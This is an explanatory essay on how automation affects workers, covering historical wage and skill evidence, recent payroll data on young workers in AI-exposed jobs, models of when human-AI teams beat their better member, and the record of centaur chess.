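Goldin and Katz (1998), in *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity*, found that better technology raised demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones in American manufacturing only from the early twentieth century. Economists describe technology and skill as complements when this happens. Because the pattern has not always held, education may be a less reliable defence against automation than Autor's account of computers raising demand for professionals might suggest.

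In the nineteenth century, by contrast, factories often used more machinery per worker than workshops did, but less skill. Skilled woodworkers shaped gun stocks by hand until factories introduced lathes that less skilled people could run. Factories broke up the crafts of shoemakers, glassblowers and smiths in similar ways.

Then some industries, including makers of cigarettes, paper, soap and canned food, adopted machinery that turned raw materials into finished goods with few workers in between. Electric motors also replaced labourers who had hauled materials around the plant. These factories needed fewer people for simple work, but still needed mechanics to keep the machines running. Goldin and Katz found that industries that used more capital per worker and got a larger share of their power from purchased electricity between 1909 and 1929 paid their production workers substantially more.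 They also found that these industries employed better-educated production workers by 1940.

New production methods in car making first lowered the share of skilled workers, then raised it. Craftsmen built the first cars, fitting each part by hand. From 1913, Ford's assembly line used large numbers of less skilled workers instead. Robots later replaced many of those workers, and the people who remained were more often skilled workers who ran the machines.

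Goldin and Katz explain the reversal by dividing factory work into two parts. Skilled workers install and maintain the machines, and unskilled workers use them to make things. More machines always mean more maintenance, but whether skilled workers gain relative to unskilled ones depends on how many people production needs. Even the maintenance work may not last. Goldin and Katz quote two writers from 1940 who noticed that crude new machines need skilled machinists to watch over them, but that much of this work disappears as the machines improve.

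Goldin and Katz's evidence covers manufacturing, which employed about a third of American workers outside farming in 1910, so it doesn't settle what happened in shops or offices. It does show that the skills employers need depend on how their machines are designed. Goldin and Katz also suggest that the rapid spread of high schools between 1910 and 1940 may have prevented the new technology from widening inequality, because the supply of educated workers grew along with the demand for them.

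### Engels' pause

Even where machines eventually raise wages for most people, the delay can be longer than a working life. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares British output and wages during the Industrial Revolution. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but average wages, adjusted for the cost of living, rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845, around the time the period ended.

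Allen estimates that the labour share fell from about 60% of national income in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, then recovered by 1900. The share going to profits more than doubled, from 20% to over 40%. He argues that new inventions made factories and machinery more valuable, so their owners earned more. They saved part of these profits and built more factories. Once they had built enough to make full use of the inventions, wages rose in line with output. In this account, the long stagnation of wages helped to fund the growth that later raised them, but people who worked only while wages were stagnant gained little from it.

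Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this, using better estimates of British output that other historians had since published. He finds that output per worker rose by only about 16% between 1770 and 1820, and wages by about 12%, which left much less growth for factory owners to keep. He also puts the labour share at 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it had fallen to 44% by 1860.

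The historians disagree partly because they use different prices. Measuring workers' living standards means comparing wages with the price of what workers buy, such as bread and rent, while measuring their share of national income requires comparing wages with the price of what the country produces. British factories were making cloth much cheaper, and much of it went abroad. A weaver's wage could therefore buy a good deal more cloth but hardly any more bread. Allen had no yearly figures for the price of national output, so he had to use the cost of living for both comparisons. Crafts's method is better on this point.

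If Crafts is right, factory owners took less from workers than Engels believed, but workers still waited a very long time for better wages. A rise of 12% over the 50 years to 1820 is about 0.2% a year, which few people would have noticed. Crafts adds that in earlier centuries, population growth as fast as Britain's would have cut wages by about a quarter. Other historians, including Gregory Clark, have estimated much faster wage growth, but neither Allen nor Crafts finds those figures more convincing.

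The cotton trades described in the last section fit either version. Power looms ruined handloom weavers while the average wage rose slowly, and an average can barely change even when some people prosper and others lose nearly everything.

### Employment since ChatGPT

The best current evidence on AI shows a similar pattern, with little change in total employment but a large change for one group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups, ranked by how much of the work a language model could help with or do.

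Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of widespread job losses from AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. This left their employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups.

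Firms mostly did this by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing more of them. The dial telephone, by contrast, mainly hurt women who already worked as operators. A firm that stops recruiting protects its existing staff but shuts out potential recruits. It also trains fewer beginners, so it may later lack experienced workers.

How people use AI seems to matter as well. Anthropic publishes data on whether users in different occupations mostly hand tasks over to its AI model, Claude, or work through them with it. Employment of the youngest workers fell most in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. Where people mostly work with the AI, employment was flat or rising, and for workers over 40 the link with rising employment was statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young workers did worse in occupations that rely on knowledge from formal education,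 while experienced workers did better in those that rely on knowledge from practice. Autor's argument about tacit knowledge would predict this pattern if AI has learned what is in textbooks but not the unwritten parts of the job.

Pay has not changed in line with employment. Changes in base salaries differed little between more and less exposed occupations, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which are large in some of the most exposed jobs. Employers may also be slow to change salaries, so the effect on pay could come later.

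Whether AI caused the gap is much less certain than the gap itself. The most exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, and comparing occupations with similar levels of education halves the relative decline in the most exposed fifth, from 18 percentage points to 9. Education might be a separate cause, for instance because the pandemic disrupted young people's studies. Or AI might affect graduates most because it has learned the kind of things they know. The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were already declining before ChatGPT appeared. But their decline continued well after the boom had unwound, even as interest rates fell.

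Other data are less clear. In a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations for young workers was 2.2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, which could be due to chance. In the payroll sample, it was 13.2 points over the same period. The ADP clients in that sample are larger than average and had to survive throughout, so some of the missing jobs could be at new, small firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss a study that attributes much of the pattern to remote work, which may make firms less willing to train beginners, but they could not reproduce its result in the payroll data. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

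On a cautious reading, AI has probably made it harder for young people to enter some occupations, but nobody has yet measured the effect well. Three and a half years is also too short to look for reinstatement, because many of the job titles in *New Frontiers* took decades to become common enough for the census to list.

### A balance that nothing guarantees

Demand for human labour seems to have survived automation because forces with different causes happened to offset each other. Machines kept taking over tasks, while higher output, new wants and new tasks kept creating demand for people. The losses and gains of tasks almost matched from 1947 to 1987. Employment held up over the next 30 years even though they no longer did.

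Acemoglu and Restrepo argued in earlier theoretical work that the balance corrects itself. If machines take over too many tasks, labour becomes cheap relative to machines, so inventors and firms have less reason to automate and more reason to find new uses for people. This force is real and may partly explain why the two effects stayed close for 40 years. But it works by making labour cheaper, so workers earn less until the correction is complete. Allen's work on Britain suggests that this can take two generations, which was too long for handloom weavers to see it completed.

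The correction also depends on people being better or cheaper than machines at the new tasks. For most of the past two centuries this was almost guaranteed, because a machine built for one task could not do another. A power loom could replace a weaver but could not do the next job he took. Autor, who thinks most commentators underrate how much machines complement people, still writes that no fundamental economic law guarantees every adult a living. General-purpose AI would make this condition harder to meet than the loom did if it could learn new tasks as quickly as people invent them.

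## When can a human-machine team beat its better member?

New tasks keep people employed only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines. But within a single task, someone who is worse than the machine overall can still improve its results by correcting some of its mistakes. To do that, the person needs evidence that the machine lacks and has to know when to use it.

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic illustration in the 1950s. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes on this night nearly every week. But he has just broken his leg, and a friend who knows this should predict that he will stay at home. The formula may be much better than the friend at predicting cinema trips in general, but broken legs are so rare that nobody included them in it.

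Meehl's example is easy because a man with a broken leg almost certainly won't go to the cinema. Most reasons to doubt the formula's prediction are weaker, such as the man looking tired that morning or saying the film sounded dull. A friend who overrules the formula for reasons like these will usually be wrong, because the man goes nearly every week.

### Good and bad corrections

In the earlier example, a person gets 70% of 1,000 cases right and a machine gets 90%. How much the two could achieve together depends on which cases each gets right. If the person's 700 right answers are all on cases the machine also gets right, the person can't correct any of the machine's mistakes, and the pair can't do better than 90%. If the 700 include all 100 cases the machine gets wrong, someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would score 100%.

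*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out how good those choices have to be. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the machine is more accurate than the person, and the pair never rejects an answer on which both agree. The pair then beats the machine only if the person is right more than half the time when overruling it. In the earlier example, the person overruled the machine 130 times and was right 40 times (31%), so the pair did worse than the machine.

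People can overrely on a machine, following its advice more than its accuracy warrants, or underrely on it, following the advice less than its accuracy warrants. Someone who always follows a machine that is more accurate than they are will at least match its score, and so beat an unaided person. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that many studies found benefits from AI advice mainly because the AI was more accurate than the people.

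Campagner and colleagues applied their rule to seven datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. They found synergy in three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the researchers suggest a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

Their own counts suggest a different explanation, underreliance on the AI. In one study, 21 medical professionals classified heartbeat recordings with a simulated AI. They were right 59% of the time alone, the AI was right 70% of the time, and together they reached 66%. The professionals disagreed with the AI 256 times. They kept their own answer in 173 of these cases and were right in 71 of them. They switched to the AI's answer in the other 83 and were also right in 71. They would have done better to switch more often. In the other three studies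 without synergy, the clinicians also kept their own answer in most disagreements, and were wrong more often than right when they did.

### A model of shared evidence

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, offer a model that puts numbers on these ideas. The group, mostly at MIT, assumes that each question has two equally likely answers and that the evidence consists of many small clues. In a physics question, the clues might be the relevant principles and the features of each possible answer. The person has some of the clues, the machine has some, and they may share some. The model uses these symbols:

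- τ_H and τ_A are the capabilities of the person (H, for human) and the machine (A, for AI). Capability measures how much evidence each has, so twice as many equally useful clues means twice the capability.
- λ is the overlap, or the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. At 0, everything from the machine is new to the person, and at 1, nothing is.
- β is trust, or how much weight the person gives the machine's evidence. At 1, the person takes it at face value, and at 0.5, the person gives it half that weight.
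- Φ turns a score into a probability. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its middle, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

Working alone, the person or the machine is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)). A capability of 1 gives Φ(0.707), or 76.0%.

When they work together, the person adds up the evidence from both sides and picks the answer that the total favours. The difficulty is that some of the machine's clues may already be in the person's own total. A doctor might read a blood test, hear that a program also suspects the disease, and feel doubly sure without realising that the program used the same test. Economists call this correlation neglect. For a person who ignores the overlap completely, the model gives:

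team accuracy = Φ( (τ_H + βτ_A) ÷ √(2 × (τ_H + β²τ_A + 2βλτ_A)) )

The numerator is how strongly the total points to the right answer on average, and the denominator is how much the total varies by chance. Overlap appears only in the last term, where it makes the total vary more, because a misleading clue that both sides have misleads the person twice.

An ideal combiner knows how much the two sources overlap and weights them accordingly. On average, this person can never do worse than the better source, because they can always ignore the other one. In this model, a team that does worse than its better member does so because of how the person uses the evidence.

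### Three worked cases

The table gives the results for three pairs. In each, the person has a capability of 1, and the double-counting person trusts the machine fully (β = 1).

| Pair | τ_A | λ | Person alone | Machine alone | Double-counting person with machine | Ideal combiner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal partners, no shared evidence | 1 | 0 | 76.02% | 76.02% | 84.13% | 84.13% |
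| Weak machine, mostly shared evidence | 0.2 | 0.9 | 76.02% | 62.41% | 75.15% | 76.05% |
| Strong machine, low overlap | 8 | 0.1 | 76.02% | 97.72% | 97.47% | 97.75% |

For the equal partners, the formula gives 2 ÷ √4 = 1, and Φ(1) is 84.1%, so the team scores eight points higher than either member. There is no overlap between the partners, so someone who ignores overlap does as well as the ideal combiner.

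Independent evidence can be worth even more when a decision needs a high level of certainty. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of real cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them is available and it flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient independently, the chance is 83.1%, which might justify a risky treatment that a single flag would not.

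The weak machine makes the person slightly less accurate. The formula gives 1.2 ÷ √3.12, or about 0.68, and accuracy falls from 76.0% to 75.2%. The machine is better than chance, but nine-tenths of its evidence is already in the person's total, so the person counts that evidence twice. Whatever the overlap, a person of this capability who trusts the machine fully never loses more than about 1.3 percentage points by double-counting. If an experiment finds a much bigger loss, other causes are probably involved.

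With the strong machine, even an overlap of 0.1 means the machine already has four-fifths of the person's evidence, because a tenth of the machine's evidence is 0.8 and the person has only 1 in total. The double-counting person gives the remaining fifth far too much influence, and the team does slightly worse than the machine alone. The ideal combiner gives the person's evidence a weight of only about 0.22 and gains 0.03 percentage points, or three extra right answers in 10,000.

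If all the person's evidence were new to the strong machine, the team would be right 98.3% of the time. That is a gain of only 0.6 points, but it removes a quarter of the machine's mistakes. So someone who is right 76% of the time can help a machine that is right 97.7% of the time, if the person has different evidence.

### When each arrangement wins

Kong and colleagues divide the possible combinations of capability and overlap into three regions. The team is most accurate in the complementarity region, the person alone in the impairment region, and the machine alone in the automation region.

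The complementarity region can be very narrow. Suppose again that the person is right 76.0% of the time, double-counts and trusts the machine fully. At an overlap of 0.9, the team is the best choice only if the machine alone is right between 73.6% and 76.8% of the time. If the machine is less accurate than that, using it makes the person less accurate, and if it is more accurate, it outperforms the team. Less overlap widens the range, and below an overlap of 0.5 there is no impairment region.

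Trusting the machine less helps the team when the machine is weak but hurts it when the machine is strong. At an overlap of 0.9, a machine needs at least 80% of the person's capability to help someone who trusts it fully, but only 60% to help someone whose trust is 0.5. At an overlap of 0.5, the same cut in trust lowers the point at which the machine alone overtakes the team from 1.62 to 1.41 times the person's capability. Telling people to trust AI more, or less, is therefore poor advice unless we know which AI they are using.

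Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually outperform the human-AI team if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. As the AI improves, a person who keeps giving their own evidence the same weight adds less and less new information, and eventually the errors they introduce outweigh its benefit. Amin and colleagues think people could delay this by learning to recognise which parts of the machine's advice are new to them. Developers could also train AI to predict what people miss.

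This conclusion depends on the overlap staying about the same as the machine improves. Amin and colleagues get this by supposing that a better machine draws more clues at random from a fixed pool. At an overlap of 0.1, a machine with ten times the person's capability has every clue that the person has, so the person adds nothing. If there is no overlap and trust is at least one half, the machine alone never overtakes the team under the formula of Kong and colleagues.

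The friend who knows about the broken leg would therefore stay useful, however good the formula became, as long as the machine had no usable record of the injury. But the data available to the machine can also grow. If the man cancels his cinema ticket online and gives the reason, the friend loses the advantage because the machine can now use that information too.

### How much weight people give to AI

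To measure trust and overlap, researchers need the person's initial answer, the machine's answer and the person's final answer to the same questions. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected such data for *ChatBench* from paid workers recruited online. Some workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning alone and then again after chatting with an AI, while others used the AI from the start. The AI was either GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b.

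Kong and colleagues analysed the data from 643 workers. Their main estimates use 2,199 pairs of answers from the 315 workers who answered first alone and then again after a definite recommendation from the AI. These workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers helped by GPT-4o scored 85.1%, less than the 88.4% GPT-4o scored alone. Workers helped by Llama scored 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both models therefore produced augmentation but no clear synergy.

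The workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that followed it 92% of the time, and accuracy rose to 87.7%. This removed most of the shortfall but didn't beat GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The rule used only the workers' confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on each question, while the workers could read the AI's explanation and sometimes see that it was wrong.

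The figure of a quarter probably overstates how stubborn the workers were. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it got the same question right in up to 50 separate attempts. The workers saw only one conversation, so they couldn't know how reliable the AI was on that question and had good reason to be cautious.

The data are much weaker evidence about double-counting. Kong and colleagues could rule out the possibility that workers ignored overlap completely, but one of their methods suggested that workers allowed for about a third of it and another that they allowed for all of it. Estimates of the overlap itself also vary. The preferred method puts it at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, while the other puts it at 0.48 and 0.37, which reverses which model has the greater overlap. ChatBench is therefore good evidence of underreliance, but it can't show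 whether correlation neglect does much harm in practice.

### Averaging and routing

In everything described so far, a person takes advice and makes the final choice. A formula can instead combine the two answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, did this with 4,800 images made harder to recognise with visual noise. People named what they saw and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and image-recognition programs gave a probability for every possible label. The researchers used images with known answers to set how much weight the formula gave to the people and to the programs.

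Confidence had a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a program, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two programs. A person and a program therefore provide more independent evidence than two people or two programs. In an unusually demanding test of complementarity, Steyvers and colleagues asked whether a person and a program together did better than two people and better than two programs. This comparison makes sense for an employer because a second program usually costs less than a person. The mixed pairs often won, but not when one member was much less accurate than the other. For example, a person paired with AlexNet, an older and weaker program, didn't always beat two people.

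Combining predictions by formula avoids human fatigue and attachment to a first opinion, but it can still count the same evidence twice. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes one method that assumes the person's predictions are independent of the model's, which is the same mistake as correlation neglect. Combining is safest when the person and the machine tend to make opposite errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that the decision-maker can then find strategies that guarantee an improvement on average.

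A third option is to send each case to either the person or the machine. Computer scientists call this learning to defer, because the software learns when to pass a case to a person. The equal partners in the table are each right 76.0% of the time and share no evidence. If the machine decides every case where its estimated chance of being right is above 76% and passes on the rest, the person judges about 48% of the cases and overall accuracy is 82.1%. Combining both sets of evidence on every case raises accuracy to 84.1%, but the person has to judge about twice as many cases.

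Routing avoids double-counting, because the person judges without the machine's advice. But it does badly when a person knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, such as a man's broken leg. The formula gives a high probability that the man will go to the cinema, so the software doesn't pass the case on, and nobody asks the friend who knows about the leg. Routing works when the machine's uncertain cases are also the ones where people have something to add. Campagner and colleagues also cite work showing that finding the best way to divide the cases is, in general, computationally infeasible.

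### Work that is more than one judgement

The model of Kong and colleagues covers a single judgement with a known right answer, which many tasks don't have. Nobody can tell whether a person was right to overrule a machine about a company's strategy until years later, if ever, so trust and overlap are hard to estimate for such work. People also use the same system repeatedly and may learn where it goes wrong. Amin and colleagues suggest adding this learning to the model. Such learning could make teams better over time, although a new version of the machine may make different mistakes.

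The model also leaves out division of labour. In a partnership like the one Licklider proposed, the person and the machine do different work, so we learn little about what each contributes by comparing their scores.

Even in ChatBench, where every question had a right answer, people influenced the AI's advice as well as accepting or rejecting it, and sometimes they made it worse. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which workers got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In most of them, the worker had not passed on the question in its original form. Workers often asked a related but ambiguous question that left out something important. Better judgement about when to trust the AI would not have helped most of these workers, because GPT-4o never gave them the right answer.

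But workers using GPT-4o also reached the right answer on some questions that GPT-4o alone got right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer, probably because of how the worker had asked. A person can therefore improve a machine's answer without knowing the right one or spotting a mistake.

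## How long did human-computer teams lead in chess?

In chess games lasting a few hours, human-computer teams were ahead of computers alone in 2005 and had probably lost their lead by 2017. People who argue that a human with a machine beats the machine alone cite chess more than any other example. Chess suits the question because every game has a clear result and the record covers several decades. The best people beat the best computers until the 1990s. Teams then beat both for a time, and computers alone now seem to be at least as good as the teams.

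Chess players call a human-computer team a centaur, after the mythical creature that is half human and half horse. A centaur team has one or more people and one or more computers running chess engines, which are programs that search through possible moves and score the resulting positions. A person makes the final choice of move.

### From León to freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov was world champion when he lost a match to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he played six games against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each man had a computer to help him and an hour for all his moves. Kasparov called this advanced chess and hoped it would produce the best chess anyone had ever played.

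A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers, but with computers they tied 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) explains that he lost his tactical advantage because the computers calculated tactics for both players. The computer seems to have helped the weaker player more, though six games are too few to be sure. No engine played alone, so the match didn't test for synergy.

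In 2005 the website Playchess held a freestyle tournament, in which people and computers could enter in any combination. Several groups of strong grandmasters entered with several computers each. According to Kasparov, the human-computer teams dominated even the strongest machines, and a strong player with a fairly weak laptop was too good for Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess.

The winner was ZackS, a team of two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. They used three computers at once and "coached" them, as Kasparov puts it, to look very deeply into positions. Coaching can help because an engine has to divide its time among many possible moves. A person who suspects that one line of play is important can enter its first few moves and start the engine's search from there, so that it reaches further along that line. With three computers, a team can explore several lines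 at once.

### Weak human, machine and better process

Kasparov concluded from ZackS's victory that a weak player with a machine and a better process beats a strong computer and, more remarkably in his view, a strong player with a machine and a worse process. His formula spread well beyond chess. In 2016 Robert Work, the US deputy defense secretary, spoke of "centaur warfighting". In 2018 the writer James Bridle wrote in The Guardian that an average player with an average computer could beat the most sophisticated supercomputer.

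The formula rests largely on that one tournament, and luck matters a lot when each team plays only a few games. Kasparov also doesn't measure a team's process separately from its results, so we know that ZackS had a better process mainly because ZackS won. To test the idea, someone would have to give many teams the same computers, judge their methods beforehand and see whether the teams with better methods kept winning.

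Later research supports part of what Kasparov said. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared ordinary chess tournaments with centaur and engine tournaments, and found that skill at ordinary chess did not predict success in centaur play. The relationship might even be negative. Yet some people were consistently better than others at working with engines. This suggests that working with an engine is a separate skill, which would explain how two amateurs could beat grandmasters. But ranking people who all use engines can't show whether the best of them would beat an engine playing alone.

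### Centaurs against engines

The 2005 event was the first of eight freestyle tournaments that the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored up to 2008. An entry called Zorchamp won the second using Hydra, the machine that had done badly against centaurs in the first. If the operators played every move Hydra selected, a machine alone had already beaten the centaurs. But the rules let them overrule it at any time, and the list of winners doesn't record whether they did.

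The winners of the other six events entered as people using software. Vasik Rajlich, who won two of those events, had written Rybka, one of the strongest engines of the time, and presumably knew better than almost anyone when to distrust it.

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2013), in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, compared 850 freestyle performances from all eight tournaments with 849 performances by engines alone from the same years. He analysed the moves with Stockfish 4, a newer engine than any of the players had used. He measured how often each entrant chose the same move as Stockfish, and how much worse the entrant's moves were on average according to Stockfish's scores.

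Freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places for matching Stockfish's moves, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100, but their average error was slightly larger than the engines'. The two measures can rank players differently because the first doesn't count how bad the other moves were. For example, a centaur that matches Stockfish on 70 moves out of 100 and loses 0.1 of a pawn on each of the other 30 gives away 3 pawns in total. An engine that matches on only 65 moves but loses 0.08 of a pawn on each of the other 35 gives away 2.8.

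Regan's comparison may be unfair to the centaurs. The engines with the smallest errors played in test matches that allowed more time than the freestyle events. Stockfish, which judged the moves, rarely spent more than 20 seconds on each, much less than the players did, and may have marked some of their best ideas as mistakes. Regan replies that a test can miss most errors and still show which of two groups made more of them. That seems reasonable for comparing hundreds of performances. His results suggest that the centaurs had a modest lead at most, whereas Kasparov had called the combination of human strategy and computer tactics "overwhelming".

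The economist Tyler Cowen saw figures similar to Regan's while writing *Average Is Over* (2013), a book about people working with intelligent machines. By then engines had improved so much that Cowen found it hard to see any major advantage for centaurs, and he doubted they would keep a significant one much longer.

In 2017 the website Infinity Chess held a freestyle tournament called the Ultimate Challenge, with $20,000 in prizes. The engine Zor won, and the best centaur, Thomas A. Anderson of Germany, came third. In an interview with Cowen that spring, Kasparov said he was still confident that a centaur with the right operator could outperform the best computers.

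Zor's victory in 2017 is only one result, but so was ZackS's in 2005. If we accept the earlier tournament as proof that centaurs were superior, we should accept the later one as proof that they no longer were. Kasparov might still have been right about the very best operators, but his claim is hard to test because whenever a centaur loses, he can say it had the wrong operator.

### What people added to the engines

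Human-computer teams kept an advantage for longer in correspondence chess. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use engines, and its standard limit of 50 days for every ten moves gives a person time to investigate ideas that an engine would pass over.

Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion, described how he worked with an engine to Nastasio (2018), in *Talking modern correspondence chess*. He sorted the possible moves by type, such as pawn moves and knight moves, and made the engine examine moves that neither he nor it had considered. He did not always choose the move with the highest score. He still used a computer from 2008. He said that people who just copied a powerful engine could get a fairly good rating but wouldn't reach the top.

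Players did much of their work before the first move. Morrow studied his opponents' earlier games to find openings that nobody had tested them on. Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world correspondence championship in 2022, prepared new opening moves in the same way. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes a game in which the engines of the day favored castling because it kept him a pawn ahead, but his opponent could then have set up a blockade and drawn. Edwards moved a rook instead, reached a different endgame and won. The engines couldn't search far enough ahead to distinguish the two endgames.

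In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a bishop move that at first seems to lose a piece. He had prepared it before the game and checked it with a computer. A month later Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, reached the same position and played a different move.

People also made longer plans than engines did. In the 32nd championship final, Edwards wanted to force his opponent, Sergey Osipov, to keep advancing one pawn. He manoeuvred for 37 moves before the pawn moved a single square. Edwards believed he could force it forward again, but this would have taken more than 50 moves, and a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. He tried another plan, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

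Software has since taken over most of this work. Online databases now score opening moves and record what other people's computers have found, so players can't keep a discovery to themselves for long. Tablebases list the correct result for every endgame position with up to seven pieces. Choosing between engines also matters less when one engine is better than the rest in nearly every position.

The largest change came when engines began to judge positions with neural networks, which learn from examples. In 2018 Morrow predicted that such engines wouldn't catch up with the knowledge in correspondence databases unless programmers added those games. Nastasio called the centaur the strongest chess player on the planet. Five years later Edwards wrote that the new engines had changed everything. When he used them to check his favourite old games, he found serious errors in almost all of them. In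 the overlap model's terms, the engines now had most of the evidence that people used to contribute.

Edwards thinks that long manoeuvres behind fixed pawns may be the main hope left for people. His game against Osipov is weak support for this, because the plan didn't win. But it shows that a person could still find a plan to try in a position where an engine found no way to make progress.

### A championship with ten winners

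Edwards won his title with a score of +2, or two more wins than losses, in 16 games. One of the wins came from a clerical error. Earlier champions had won by much more, such as Hans Berliner, who scored +12 in the fifth championship, in the 1960s. ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* records six wins and ten draws for Marjan Šemrl in the event that began in 2009. *World Championship 29 Final* records three wins and 13 draws for Aleksandr Dronov in 2018.

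Draws became more common as winning scores fell. The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) has counted the draws in the first 32 finals. Gian-Maria Tani, the ICCF official in charge of title tournaments, gives the figures for the next two finals in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) and the following year's report (Tani, 2026).

| Final | Years | Games counted | Draws | Share drawn |
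|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 22 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 52 | 43% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 105 | 71 | 68% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 136 | 101 | 74% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 136 | 120 | 88% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 93% |
| 34th | since December 2024 | about 57 so far | all | 100% |

Draws were already becoming more common before engines could help strong players, so computers don't explain the whole increase. The small drop in draws in the 32nd final is misleading because one player lost 13 of his 16 games. At most four of the 120 games between the other players had a winner.

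The only wins in the 33rd final were the ten given to opponents of Dronov, a three-time champion, after he died during the event. Those ten players became joint champions, while the other six, who had drawn with him, missed the title. A contributor to *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, correctly counted 126 draws in this final but left out the ten wins, reporting no decisive games.

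By August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games in the 34th final, and all of those games were draws. The ICCF had planned for 17 players but could find only 15 who had qualified and wanted to take part. However, Tani reports that entries for the preliminary round rose by 23% in 2026, so many people evidently enjoy this kind of chess even though it has become so hard to win.

Correspondence players expected the change but thought it would take longer. ChessBase's *Correspondence Chess* (2015) described draw rates of 80% to 90% as a crisis. Morrow told Nastasio in 2018 that within 25 years a careful player with a strong engine and a good database would effectively play "solved" chess. Seven years later, the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel wrote in *Not all draws are the same* (2025) that around 98% of games in many tournaments were draws.

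### Why the draws don't settle the question

People may still improve a team's play without changing its results. Chess is probably a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake. If so, a better player can't beat an opponent who is good enough to avoid such mistakes. Similarly, two adults who know noughts and crosses will draw every game, even if one of them is far cleverer.

In chess, a player needs a fairly large advantage to win. Engines measure advantages in pawns, and on Stockfish's current scale, a score of +1.00 means the better side has about a 50% chance of winning. According to a contributor to *ELO rating*, top engines nearly always draw even from an opening scored at +0.80. If a person's ideas added 0.2 of a pawn, the position would improve but the game would still be a draw.

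Another problem with using the championship as evidence is that every player has an engine, as in León, so the games compare one centaur with another. If each person improved their engine's play by the same amount, the improvements would cancel out.

Still, because of the draws, human input now almost never changes the result of a game played from the normal starting position with days for each move. A person can also make the result worse. One player in *ELO rating* cited a recent loss in an ICCF qualifying game as proof that engines could still improve. Another replied that even a weak engine immediately rated the losing move as a huge blunder, worth about six pawns, and blamed the human for interfering. Whether the player distrusted the engine or just entered the wrong move, an engine playing alone would have avoided the mistake.

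### A match that could settle it

The simplest experiment would be to enter an engine in an ICCF tournament and play every move it chose. A contributor to *ELO rating* suggested giving Stockfish three minutes a move and predicted that it would draw every game. That result would show that centaurs couldn't beat Stockfish, but not that they were no better than it.

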